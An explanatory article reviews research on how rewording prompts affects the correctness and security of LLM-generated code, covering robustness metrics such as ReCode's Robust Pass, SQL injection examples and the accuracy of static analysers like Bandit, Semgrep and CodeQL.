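# Robustness to Prompt Changes and the Security of AI-Generated Code

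## What do robustness and security mean for generated code?

A large language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large amount of text. If that text includes source code, the model can write programs. A developer types a request (the prompt), such as "write a function that looks up a user by name", and the model returns code. Many software engineers now work this way every day, using assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code.

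Researchers test the resulting code for robustness and security, among other properties. Robustness here mainly means whether the code still works when the developer words the request differently. Security means whether an attacker can exploit the code to cause harm. Researchers don't yet know whether a model that does well on one tends to do well on the other.

### From a request to a program

A model writes code one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Pass@k*). The software running the model then draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. The whole prompt feeds into every step, so even a changed comma can shift the probabilities a little. Because each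 step involves a draw, the same prompt can also lead to different programs, which may differ only in a variable name or in their whole approach.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly each token is chosen. A high temperature flattens the probability distribution, so unlikely tokens are chosen more often. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token. Jiang and colleagues describe this output as deterministic, but a little variation remains. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) attributes this variation to hardware, such as the way graphics processors run calculations concurrently, and adds that OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature.

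How much the variation that remains at temperature 0 matters depends on whether one compares program text or test verdicts. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6, at temperature 0, produced between 6 and 11 different programs per experiment. All were correct, but they differed in names, comments and layout. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) compared the test verdicts of three programs per prompt, generated at temperature 0 with three openly available models. The verdicts disagreed in only 2 of 324 cases.

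At higher temperatures, random sampling makes the effects of rewording a prompt much harder to study. If generated code passes its tests under one wording and fails under another, the cause may be the wording or chance, and the only way to tell is to run the same prompt repeatedly. The same problem applies to security. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), which compares C++ code written by models and by people, uses three independent solutions per model and task to test whether a vulnerability is a reproducible property of a model or an accident of one sample.

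All this describes a single completion, where one prompt produces one piece of code. Many current tools run the model as an agent that reads files, runs commands and tests, and revises its work in a loop. Jiang and colleagues point out that such runs are slow and costly, and that an engineer will normally do one run and need it to succeed. At each step of the loop, the model still samples its output token by token.

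### Working code

A program is functionally correct if it does what the request describes. In practice researchers settle the matter with tests: they run the program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Since one sample from a model proves little, they usually generate several programs for each task and report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k programs passes. If c out of n generated programs pass, the estimate for one task is

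pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose 4 programs out of 10 pass. Then pass@1 is 0.4, while pass@5 is 1 − 6/252, or about 0.98. The higher figure suits a developer who will try five programs and keep one that works. It would be a poor guide to safety, because a developer who runs only functional tests has no way of picking out the safe program among the five.

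### Secure code

Security concerns what a program does when someone tries to misuse it. The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that maintains the standard catalogue of software flaws, distinguishes weaknesses from vulnerabilities. A weakness is a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw that results from a weakness and that someone can exploit, compromising the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Studies of generated code often call a short function "vulnerable" if it contains a weakness, since the function has no surrounding system in which anyone could exploit it.

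The catalogue is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), public since 2006. MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* contains 956 numbered types of weakness in software and hardware. Researchers can use the numbers to specify which weaknesses they tested for. A test for one CWE can rule out only that weakness, so "secure" in a study nearly always means free of the weaknesses the researchers looked for.

CWE-89 is SQL injection, which stands second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases, and the request to look up a user by name shows how the weakness arises. Here are two Python functions that a model might plausibly return:

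```python
# Joined version
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

# Parameterised version
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

The joined version pastes the name into the text of the command. The parameterised version uses a question mark as a placeholder and sends the name to the database separately. Given the name Alice, both versions return Alice's record, so both pass a test that checks for it.

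Now let an attacker enter `x' OR 'a'='a` as the name, a string adapted from an example in MITRE's *CWE-89*. In the joined version the apostrophe after the x closes the quoted name, and the database treats the rest as part of the command:

```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition holds for every row, and the function returns the whole users table. The parameterised version searches for a person whose name is that string and finds nobody. In *Extract placeholders howto from sqlite3 tutorial*, a change to Python's documentation, Aasland, Gerlach and Melotti (2022) told programmers to always use placeholders, as this version does, when they put values into SQL.

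An ordinary name can also break the joined version. The apostrophe in O'Reilly ends the quoted text too early, and the database rejects the command. A tester who tries O'Reilly will therefore catch the flaw even without thinking about security, but testing only with Alice would miss it. Some fixes also stop the program from working correctly. MITRE notes that removing the apostrophe might reduce the risk of injection, but the program would then handle the wrong name.

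Function and security thus give four cases, here judged by the test with Alice and the attack above:

| | Resists the attack | Open to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the test** | The parameterised version | The joined version |
| **Fails the test** | A function that always returns an empty list | A joined version that searches the wrong column |

The empty-list function is safe but useless, so Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, count a program as secure only if it also passes its functional tests. The joined version is more troublesome in practice because it works. People notice when a program fails its tests, but Siddiq and colleagues note that a flaw in a working program may stay hidden until somebody exploits it.

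### When the wording changes

The judgments in the table apply to one program, written for one wording of the request. The developer could instead have typed "fetch the record of the person with this name". Researchers call a controlled change to the request a *prompt perturbation*, and it can be anything from one altered character to a rewritten sentence. The perturbation is meaning-preserving if the request still describes the same program. Most typos preserve meaning, but a typo in the name of a database column may not, because the developer has then, strictly speaking, asked for a different program.

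*Functional robustness* is the degree to which a model's code keeps passing functional tests when the prompt is perturbed, and *security robustness* is the degree to which the code stays free of a given weakness under the same conditions. A *flip* is a change of verdict on one task, such as from secure to vulnerable.

The two kinds of robustness can come apart completely. Imagine three models, each of which receives ten wordings of the lookup request:

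- Model A writes the parameterised version every time.
- Model B writes the joined version every time.
- Model C writes the parameterised version for five wordings and the joined version for the other five.

All thirty programs pass the test with Alice, so all three models have perfect functional robustness. But the share of vulnerable programs is 0% for model A, 100% for model B and 50% for model C. Counting flips in the security verdict is not enough, because model B's verdict never changes even though all its programs are vulnerable.

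Both kinds of flip occur in real models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reproduces a functional example from ReCode, an early benchmark for robustness to changed prompts. The model CodeGen-16B-mono solved a task as originally written but failed it when the function had a slightly different name. In a security example, Sternfeld and colleagues asked DeepSeek-Coder-33B for a function that unpacks an archive into a given folder, and the model included a guard against files that would land outside that folder. When they replaced the comma after "otherwise" in the description with a capital V, the model left out the guard. According to Sternfeld and colleagues, earlier work on perturbed prompts had measured only whether the code still functioned, so it would have missed a change like this one.

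### Two meanings of "robust"

The literature uses "robust" in two senses that are easy to confuse. So far the word has described a model whose code does not get worse when the prompt changes. The studies that *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) gathers under "robustness" mostly use it this way; one, for example, gave GitHub Copilot differently worded descriptions of the same function. Programmers have also long called a program robust if it copes with bad input, which means it checks for missing values, empty lists and out-of-range numbers before acting on them. In this second sense the word describes a piece of code, and researchers can assess it without changing a prompt.

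Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, studied robustness in this programmers' sense. They gave four small models, with between 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, 230 Java tasks from real open-source projects and compared the results with the code people had written for the same tasks. Their yardstick was the set of elementary conditions, such as `x > 5`, in each program's control statements. If A is the set of conditions in the generated program and B the set in the human one, their index is

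RRI = (|A ∩ B| + α|A \ B|) / |B| − 1,

where A \ B contains the conditions that only the generated program has and α is a weight. A negative value means that the generated program is less robust than the human one. On average 43.1% of the generated programs that compiled fell below zero, while 14.1% scored above it.

Li and colleagues then read 400 of the low-scoring programs by hand. Over 90% of the problems they found were missing conditional checks, most commonly a check for a null (absent) value. About 70% of the problems were at the first line of the function, where such checks usually go. The models had often come close to writing the checks. In 69% of the cases where a conditional statement was missing, "if" was among the three most probable tokens at the point where it was needed.

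The index is crude because Li and colleagues set α to 1, which makes the numerator a count of the conditions in the generated program. A program with three pointless checks therefore scores as well as one with three necessary ones. The manual reading is better evidence, though it covers only small models from 2024.

Neither measure would show which version of the lookup function is secure. A check that returns nothing when the name is missing would make the joined version more robust in the programmers' sense, but the attack would still work. The parameterised version resists the attack without any check. The two senses of robustness overlap somewhat, since the archive guard was a check on input and DeepSeek-Coder dropped it because the prompt had changed. From here on, robustness means stability under changed prompts unless otherwise stated.

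### The question

With these terms, the question has two parts. One is whether, across a large number of models, those with higher functional robustness produce a smaller share of programs that contain a weakness. Models A, B and C show that the definitions don't require this, but those models are invented, and the pattern might still be strong among real ones.

If they do, the second part is whether the robustness causes the security. It might not, because a larger model with better training data could be both steadier under rewording and more familiar with placeholders. In that case, making a model steadier in some other way would not reduce its vulnerabilities. Robustness may also help directly, since a model that reacts less to stray characters should leave out fewer guards because of typos. But this only helps if the model already writes the guard. Training model B to be even steadier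 would only make it write the joined version more consistently.

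## How is robustness to changed prompts measured?

Researchers measure functional robustness by experiment. They start from a benchmark, a fixed collection of programming tasks with tests. A widely used one, HumanEval, contains 164 hand-written Python problems. Each prompt gives the first line of a function, a description of what the function should do and a few example outputs. The experiment then runs as follows:

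1. The model writes code for the original prompt, and the researchers run the task's tests on it.
2. A script changes the prompt in a controlled way, usually producing several variants.
3. The model writes new code for each variant, with the same settings as before.
4. The researchers run the same tests on the new code.
5. They compare the new verdicts with the original one.

Reusing the tests makes sense only if the perturbation preserves the prompt's meaning. If a variant described a different program, correct code would fail the old tests.

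Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, built the first benchmark around this procedure, and later studies still borrow its perturbations and its scores.

### Four families of change

ReCode contains more than 30 automatic transformations in four families. The first family changes the docstring, the description in quotation marks at the top of a Python function.

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
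| Docstring | "Write a function" becomes "Wrihe a function" |
| Function name | `find_char_long` becomes `findCharLong` |
| Code syntax | A `for` loop becomes an equivalent `while` loop |
| Code format | An empty line appears between the description and the code |

Syntax and format changes need code to modify, so for these two families Wang and colleagues added the first half of a correct solution to the prompt for the model to complete. This makes the tasks easier. CodeGen-16B-mono, the strongest model they tested, solved 30.5% of HumanEval from the description alone and 54.9% with half the solution provided. Scores for syntax changes therefore have a different baseline from scores for docstring changes.

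### Three scores

Many of the transformations are random: a typo can land on any letter. Wang and colleagues therefore made five variants of each prompt per transformation and scored the worst case. Robust Pass counts a task only if the model's code passes the tests for every variant. With s variants per task and n rounds of generation, the formula follows that of pass@k:

RP_s@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − rc, k) / C(n, k)],

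where rc is the number of rounds in which the code for all s variants passes. With one round and k = 1, it reduces to the share of tasks that survive all their variants.

Robust Drop expresses the loss relative to the original result:

RD_s@k = (pass@k − RP_s@k) / pass@k.

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks from the original prompts, and for 45 of the 100 it solves all five prompt variants. Its Robust Pass is 45%, and its Robust Drop is (60 − 45) / 60, or 25%.

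Robust Relative counts changes of verdict in both directions. For one program per prompt it is

RR_s@1 = (RC⁻ + RC⁺) / N,

where N is the number of tasks, RC⁻ counts tasks that the model solved originally but failed on at least one variant, and RC⁺ counts tasks that it failed originally but solved on at least one variant. If the 45 robust tasks in the example all belong to the original 60, then RC⁻ is 15. Say that 8 of the 40 failed tasks succeed under some variant. Robust Relative is then (15 + 8) / 100, or 23%.

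Improvements count because they also show that the result depended on the wording. Another model might have the same 60 and 45 but 25 improved tasks. Its Robust Drop would still be 25%, but its Robust Relative would be 40%. Robust Drop alone would not show that this model's code is much less predictable.

The choice of score can decide which model looks most robust. Wang and colleagues tested nine models from the CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J families, and under docstring changes on HumanEval each of the three scores had a different winner:

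| Model | Original pass rate | Robust Pass (higher is better) | Robust Drop (lower is better) | Robust Relative (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B-mono | 30.5% | **12.8%** | 58.0% | 35.4% |
| CodeGen-2B-mono | 23.2% | 12.2% | **47.4%** | 20.7% |
| GPT-J-6B | 12.2% | 3.7% | 70.0% | **11.0%** |

GPT-J has the best Robust Relative score largely because it solved only about 20 tasks and so had few to lose. Robust Pass has the opposite bias, since it favors models that are already good at programming. Whether robust models also turn out to be secure may therefore depend on which score is used.

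The test behind these figures is also much stricter than it looks. In the results above, a task counts as robust to docstring changes only if the model solves it under all ten docstring transformations, with five variants each, so one failure in fifty prompts disqualifies it. The same rule produced the most dramatic result in ReCode: on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, CodeGen-16B-mono fell from 57.1% to 3.8% under syntax changes. Adding variants can lower Robust Pass but never raise it, so two studies are comparable only if they used the same number of variants.

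Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, sort the variants of a prompt by their distance from the original and test them in that order until the model's code fails, so the number of variants tested is not fixed. The score consists of the average distance to the first failure and the average distance that was still safe. It depends on how one measures the distance between two descriptions. They tested Gemini-pro, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon 7B, all now old models, and found them less robust on complex tasks and on topics such as multi-threading.

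### Changes that people really make

A script that alters prompts can make changes that no developer would, so Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NLPerturbator*, asked practitioners which changes occur in real requests. They drew 25 kinds of change from 43 papers and their own experience, and asked 52 people who had used language models to write code about them. For 18 kinds, the most common answer was that the change does occur. Respondents rejected several kinds that earlier robustness studies had used, such as randomly shuffling the letters of a word.

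Chen and colleagues then applied the 18 kinds of change, plus three combinations, to HumanEval and MBPP and tested six open models with 6 to 15.5 billion parameters. The most harmful change was rewording "Write a function" as the polite question "Can you write a function". It caused the largest single drop in the study, lowering InCoder's pass@1 on MBPP from 19.7% to 15.6%, a relative loss of 21.2%. In another case, the question form led WizardCoder to swap True and False in a function that checks whether a number is odd.

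Typical losses were far smaller. Averaged over all models and changes, pass@1 fell from 31.8% to 30.9% on HumanEval and from 47.1% to 46.2% on MBPP. ReCode's losses of half or more are larger partly because of how it scores. Chen and colleagues report the average result for each kind of change, while ReCode counts a task as solved only if the model solves every one of its dozens of variants. A developer who types one request can expect a result close to the average. The worst case matters more to a company with thousands of developers, who will together try most wordings.

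### Other languages and larger models

ReCode covers only Python. Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, extended its method to Java, C++ and JavaScript. They also replaced HumanEval's roughly seven tests per task with an average of more than 700. The stricter tests exposed more wrong programs for both original and perturbed prompts, but perturbation caused about the same relative loss.

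All six models performed worse in all three languages when prompts changed. Rabbi and colleagues call C++ the most fragile language overall, but their two strongest models, Magicoder and a Qwen coding model, declined least in C++ when the docstring changed. A model's robustness score in one language is therefore a poor predictor of its score in another.

They also conclude that larger models are not reliably more robust. Under docstring changes in Java, the CodeGen model with 6 billion parameters had a Robust Drop of 66%, against 56% for the 2-billion version. In C++ the larger one did better, with 50% against 57%. These percentages rest on very few tasks. Both models solved only about 25 of the 164 Java tasks with the original prompts, and their Robust Pass differs by roughly two tasks. In earlier tests by Wang and colleagues, average Robust Pass rose from 17.4% for the 2-billion version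 of CodeGen-mono to 21.7% for the 16-billion version, but average Robust Relative worsened from 27.9% to 35.9%. These results are weak evidence about today's models, which are far larger.

### Newer models

The models in these studies are mostly outdated, so the losses just described should not be read as estimates for current assistants. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but only on multiple-choice questions. Typos lowered Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.6% to 74.4%, and extra spaces between words lowered it to 72.2%. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 fell from 74.0% to 64.6% when typos were added. Paraphrases hardly affected Opus 4.5 but lowered GPT-5's accuracy by up to 5.7 points. Having Opus 4.5 reason in writing before it answered reduced its average loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

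Romanou and colleagues tested two openly available models on HumanEval coding tasks. Word-level changes, such as typos and split words, cut Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The scores fell because the models copied the damage into their programs, writing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which Python cannot run even though the logic is right. The starting scores are also suspiciously low, since the much smaller Qwen model tested by Rabbi and colleagues solved 55% to 60% of the same tasks in other languages. The test set-up probably accounts for part of the failure.

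A single perturbation changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Putting quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt changed the order most. A ranking by robustness therefore needs to be based on many kinds of perturbation.

All these experiments give the model one attempt, whereas agents work in a loop. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* tested a loop in which the model translates C code into Rust, receives compiler errors and differences in behaviour between the two programs, and then repairs its translation. The loop reduced the differences in robustness between GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4. If that holds for code generation in general, single-attempt scores exaggerate how much prompt wording matters to people who use agents, although a loop can repair only the problems its checks detect.

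### Does the request still mean the same?

Automatic perturbations can change what the prompt asks for. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a script replaced "odd" with its synonym "queer" in a task about odd numbers. Respondents had rated synonym substitution the most realistic change, yet only 21.3% of the script's substitutions on HumanEval looked natural. Chen and colleagues therefore inspected every perturbed prompt and rewrote the bad ones by hand.

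Wang and colleagues used a parser to identify the names of functions, variables and types so that the docstring transformations would not change them. Five people who knew Python then compared a sample of 150 perturbed prompts with their originals. For 90% of the pairs, at least three of the five judged that the meaning was exactly preserved.

Worst-case scoring magnifies the effect of variants that alter the meaning of the prompt. If one variant in ten does so and these variants are distributed at random, 41% of tasks with five variants will have at least one. A model that follows the altered request may then fail the task. The example outputs in the prompt often still make the intention clear, so the actual effect is probably smaller.

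Human ratings have weaknesses too. In a study by Rabbi and colleagues, two annotators gave 300 pairs an average similarity of about 0.95 out of 1. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only between 0.06 and 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This measure comes out low when nearly all ratings are high, but the result still gives little reason to trust the ratings of doubtful cases. Automatic similarity scores are not a reliable substitute. Wang and colleagues used one that gave "interperse" and "intErpErse" a score of 0.21 out of 1, though the two differ only in capitalization.

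Romanou and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a change preserves meaning if the expected answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. Of the cases they checked, 99.8% met this definition. It suits questions better than code, because a person can read "numbe r" as "number", but a space inside a name in a program is an error. ReCode uses a parser to protect names from such changes.

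### Wording or chance?

The other difficulty is sampling noise, which especially affects worst-case scores. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each task, whatever the wording, its chance of solving five variants in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Its Robust Drop would be 34%, although the wording has no effect.

Wang and colleagues avoided most of this by working at temperature 0, where test verdicts hardly varied in Sternfeld and colleagues' repeated runs. But researchers then see only one program per wording. A rewording may cut the chance of a correct program from 95% to 55% without changing that one program, and a trivial rewording may change it if two tokens were almost equally likely.

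Rabbi and colleagues describe their setting as greedy, which means temperature 0, but report a temperature of 0.2 and one program per variant, so some of their Robust Drop must be noise. Noise cannot explain all of it, because Magicoder lost 34% under syntax changes and only 9% under format changes. Both tests used the same Java tasks and the same number of variants, so noise should have affected them about equally.

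Romanou and colleagues face the same problem with a different score. They split the variation in a model's results into a part due to the tasks and a part due to the prompts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Consider two models that are each right half the time. One always solves the same half of the tasks, so all its variation comes from the tasks. The other solves every task under half of the wordings, so all its variation comes from the prompts. By this measure, prompts accounted for roughly half the variation in most of the open models. But Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, and they point out that V_prompt therefore includes sampling noise and gives only an upper limit for the effect of wording.

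The alternative to temperature 0 is to generate many programs per wording and apply a significance test. Suppose 18 of 20 programs pass for the original prompt and 11 of 20 for the variant. According to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small groups, a gap at least this wide would appear about 3% of the time if the wording made no difference. For a single task, most researchers would accept that as evidence of an effect.

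The gap between 18 and 11 is much weaker evidence when the task is one of many in a benchmark. With 164 tasks and the usual threshold of 5%, chance can produce about eight apparent effects. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.03% here. The gap is then no longer statistically significant. Researchers can generate more programs per task, or test only whether the pass rate changed over the whole benchmark. Chen and colleagues generated 15 programs per prompt, which makes their averages steadier, but small differences remain hard to interpret. For instance, StarCoder's pass@1 on HumanEval rose from 33.9% to 34.4% when the prompts contained stray capital letters.

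None of these scores includes a security check, so even a study that solved both problems would measure only whether the code works. Model B, whose lookup function is vulnerable to injection, would get a Robust Pass of 100%.

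## How do static analysers judge generated code, and how reliable are they?

The easiest security check to run on generated code is a static analyser, which scans the source code for weaknesses without running it. Researchers rely heavily on these tools. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) reviewed nine papers from 2025 on model-generated code, eight of which used a static analyser.

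### From patterns to data flow

Bandit, a tool for Python, parses a program into a syntax tree whose nodes include every call, assignment and string, then runs a set of checks on the nodes. One check looks for text that resembles an SQL command and is assembled from pieces. The joined version of the lookup function matches because it adds a name to "SELECT * FROM users". The parameterised version does not match, since it contains a single fixed string.

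Semgrep rules look like the code they search for, with wildcards for the parts that vary. A simple rule might be `$DB.execute("..." + $X)`, which matches any database call whose argument joins fixed text to something else. This rule would miss the joined version, which builds its command one line before the call. More elaborate Semgrep rules can track a value across lines.

*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes a procedure in which CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, turns source code into a database and researchers query it for particular CWEs. The database includes graphs of how data moves through the program. Many of the queries use taint tracking, defining sources, where untrusted data enters the program, and sinks, where that data can do harm. CodeQL reports every path from a source to a sink unless a step along the way makes the data safe.

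The lookup function has no source of its own, since `name` is only a parameter. Suppose a web page calls it:

```python
@app.route("/user")
def user_page():
    db = sqlite3.connect("users.db")
    name = request.args["name"]
    return find_user(db, name)
```

With the joined version, taint tracking runs as follows:

1. `request.args["name"]` holds whatever the visitor typed. It is a source, so `name` is tainted.
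2. The page passes `name` to `find_user`, and the taint goes with it.
3. The plus signs paste `name` into `query`, which is now tainted too.
4. `db.execute(query)` runs `query` as a command. This is a sink, and CodeQL reports SQL injection.

In the parameterised version, `query` is fixed text, so it is never tainted. The tainted name reaches `execute` only as the second argument, which the database treats as a value. That argument is not a sink, so CodeQL reports nothing, and its verdicts on both versions are correct.

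### How errors arise

Without the web page, CodeQL's standard query has no source to start from and will usually miss the joined version. This matters because in many benchmarks the model writes only one isolated function. Bandit would still flag the function, since its check doesn't depend on where `name` came from. For the same reason, it would flag a program that picks a table name from two constants and joins it to a command, even though no attacker can influence the result.

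Static analysers sometimes miss a weakness because they have no rule for it. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files, and neither tool reported any cases of CWE-916, password hashing that is easy to crack because it is too fast to compute. The researchers later demonstrated nine cases by running the code.

Other weaknesses depend on details that a general rule does not cover. In an example from Firouzi and Ghafari, GPT-4o wrote a check meant to allow redirects only to example.com, and the static tools reported no risk. However, the address `https://example.com@evil.com` may pass the check because it begins with the expected text. A browser treats everything between `https://` and the @ as a user name and goes to evil.com.

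A warning can also be generally sound but inappropriate for the task. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes a Semgrep rule that flags servers listening on the address 0.0.0.0, because they accept connections from outside. The specification in BaxBench, a set of web-application tasks, requires this address because the tests could not otherwise reach the server.

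Finally, code may be too broken to analyse. Bandit needs a valid syntax tree, and a stray space inside a name can prevent Python from building one. Bandit then produces no findings for the file, so a script that counts only findings will record the program as clean.

### How often the verdicts are right

Two numbers describe these errors. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are insecure, and recall is the share of insecure programs that the tool flags:

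precision = TP / (TP + FP),  recall = TP / (TP + FN),

where TP is the number of insecure programs with a warning, FP the number of secure programs with a warning, and FN the number of insecure programs without one. Precision means little without the base rate, the share of all programs that are insecure. A tool that flagged programs at random would have a precision equal to the base rate.

Firouzi and Ghafari compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human judgment. A trained reviewer labelled 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o, checking each for the one weakness its task targeted, and a second reviewer checked a sample of 108. By these labels, 39% of the programs were vulnerable. Both tools did better than chance. CodeQL had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.34, so it missed about two thirds of the vulnerable programs. Semgrep had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.54.

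Semgrep rated 60% of the programs secure and the reviewers rated 61% secure, but these figures were close only because Semgrep's false alarms and misses, roughly 200 of each, cancelled out. Errors like these might not invalidate a study that compares the average vulnerability rates of models. They are a bigger problem for a perturbation study that counts flips, because each flip depends on two individual verdicts.

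Lunghi and colleagues compared the verdicts of two static analysers, Bandit and Semgrep, with independent security checks. They used Python programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote for three benchmarks. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks with security tests. For BaxBench, they used 84 tasks and attacked the running applications. For RiskyPy, which has 73 tasks, another language model judged security. RiskyPy's creators kept a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution to it. The table covers only programs that worked and gives the range across the three models.

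| Benchmark | Insecure (base rate) | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0–87.3% | 3.5–5.9% | 75.0–83.3% | 4.2–5.6% |
| BaxBench | 41.0–66.7% | 34.3–83.3% | 38.6–70.0% | 32.4–87.5% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5–58.0% | 75.5–89.6% | 47.6–61.2% | 80.0–93.8% |

On SecEvalPlus, the analysers missed nearly all the insecure programs. DeepSeek wrote 347 working programs over three runs, and about 215 of them failed a security test. The analysers flagged 12 programs, 9 of which were insecure. Many of the weaknesses in this benchmark have no textual pattern that a rule could match.

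The analysers had very high recall on RiskyPy, but only because they flagged almost every program. Of DeepSeek's 211 working programs, about 96 were insecure. The analysers caught 90 of them but also flagged 99 of the 115 secure ones. Precision was therefore 47.6%, barely above the base rate of 45.5%, so a warning was almost no help in telling whether a program was insecure.

The highest BaxBench figures come from only 12 working programs. The results also don't cover CodeQL, which Lunghi and colleagues left out because it is too slow to run after every line of code, as their main experiment required.

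### Do the warnings help the model?

That experiment tested whether a model writes safer code when it receives the warnings. In a method called Steering, Semgrep checks the program after each new line. If Semgrep raises a warning, Steering deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning to the prompt and lets the model continue. Lunghi and colleagues compared Steering with several other methods, including FDSP and Self-Refine. FDSP repairs finished programs using Bandit's report, while in Self-Refine the model criticises its own code without an analyser.

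The main score was the secure-and-functional rate, the share of all programs that both work and are secure. Only DeepSeek on RiskyPy improved significantly. Its rate rose from 52.5% to 64.4% with Steering and to 66.2% with FDSP. Self-Refine reached 63.5% without an analyser, so much of the gain did not depend on one. Steering used less than a tenth as many tokens as Self-Refine, but it also reduced the share of programs that worked from 96.3% to 82.2%.

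On BaxBench, Steering lowered DeepSeek's secure-and-functional rate from 38.9% to 28.6%, mostly because of the warning about 0.0.0.0. The prompt included an instruction to ignore any recommendation that conflicted with the task, but the models still removed the required address in 79 of 83 cases.

The usefulness of a warning also depended on the repair it required. Python's `eval` function runs text as code, and removing it usually means restructuring the program. After warnings about `eval`, DeepSeek produced a secure, working program in 21 of 33 cases and broke no programs, while Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 2 of 63 cases and broke 23 programs.

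These results also show that analyser scores can overstate security gains when the same kind of tool has guided the model. On RiskyPy, four analyser-guided methods on three models gave twelve comparisons with unguided generation. The share of programs that worked and had no warnings rose significantly in all twelve, but the independent judge confirmed a significant security gain in only two. A model can remove the pattern that triggers a warning and still leave the program exploitable.

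### Running the code, or proving it faulty

Pourleyli and colleagues measured how much insecure code passes static checks. Bandit and Semgrep gave no warnings for 654 of their 1,355 files. A language model, GPT-5.4-nano, searched these 654 files for possible weaknesses and tried to exploit each one in an isolated environment. It confirmed an exploit in 83 files (12.7%), or 95 (14.5%) if partial successes are included.

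This rate is not a good estimate for ordinary generated code, because 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses came from RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky programs. In SecurityEval, the set closest to normal programming tasks, the model confirmed only 2 of 37 candidates. The same model proposed and confirmed the weaknesses, so it may have repeated its own mistakes. But it tried to exploit only the weaknesses it had proposed, so the files may contain more.

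*The Illusion of Safety* covers 8,918 C++ solutions to competition problems, written by three open models and by people. The static tool cppcheck flagged 34% to 46% of the models' programs, depending on the model, and 45% of the human ones, mostly for code quality. The study also used sanitizers, which are checks that a compiler builds into a program to report memory errors and undefined behaviour while it runs. These revealed a difference that the static results had hidden, with errors in 9.3% of the models' compiled programs and 2.6% of the human ones. After adjustment for shared tasks and for how many tests each program passed, a model's program still had about twice the odds of an error.

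Sanitizers detect only errors that occur on the inputs tried. Formal verification covers many inputs at once by turning the program into logical formulas. *The Illusion of Safety* also used ESBMC, a model checker that searches all inputs but follows each loop for a limited number of iterations, here ten. Sanitizers flagged 657 of the programs that had run tests, ESBMC flagged 1,280, and only 120 appeared in both groups. In one program, the sanitizer reported a counter that overflowed after more than two billion iterations of a loop, which ESBMC missed because it stopped at ten. ESBMC found an overflow for the smallest possible integer, which none of the tests included. Many of ESBMC's findings depend on inputs that the problem statement rules out.

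Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, used Z3, a solver that determines whether any values satisfy a formula. Many of the flaws they studied are in C code that reserves memory for n integers with `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`. If n is 2³⁰ + 1 and each integer takes four bytes, the product is 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4 in 32-bit arithmetic. The program then reserves space for one integer but may write more than a billion. Blain and Noiseux took 90 flaws for which Z3 had found such values and ran six other tools on the code. The six together missed 88, and CodeQL missed all 90.

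This is good evidence that common analysers miss arithmetic overflow, but it is not a fair general ranking. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes COBALT, the analyser they compared with the others, and COBALT had found all 90 flaws, so the comparison cannot show what COBALT misses. The proofs also assume 32-bit arithmetic and an unrestricted n. The multiplication above would not wrap around on a 64-bit computer, and another function may limit n in a complete program.

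### Language models as judges

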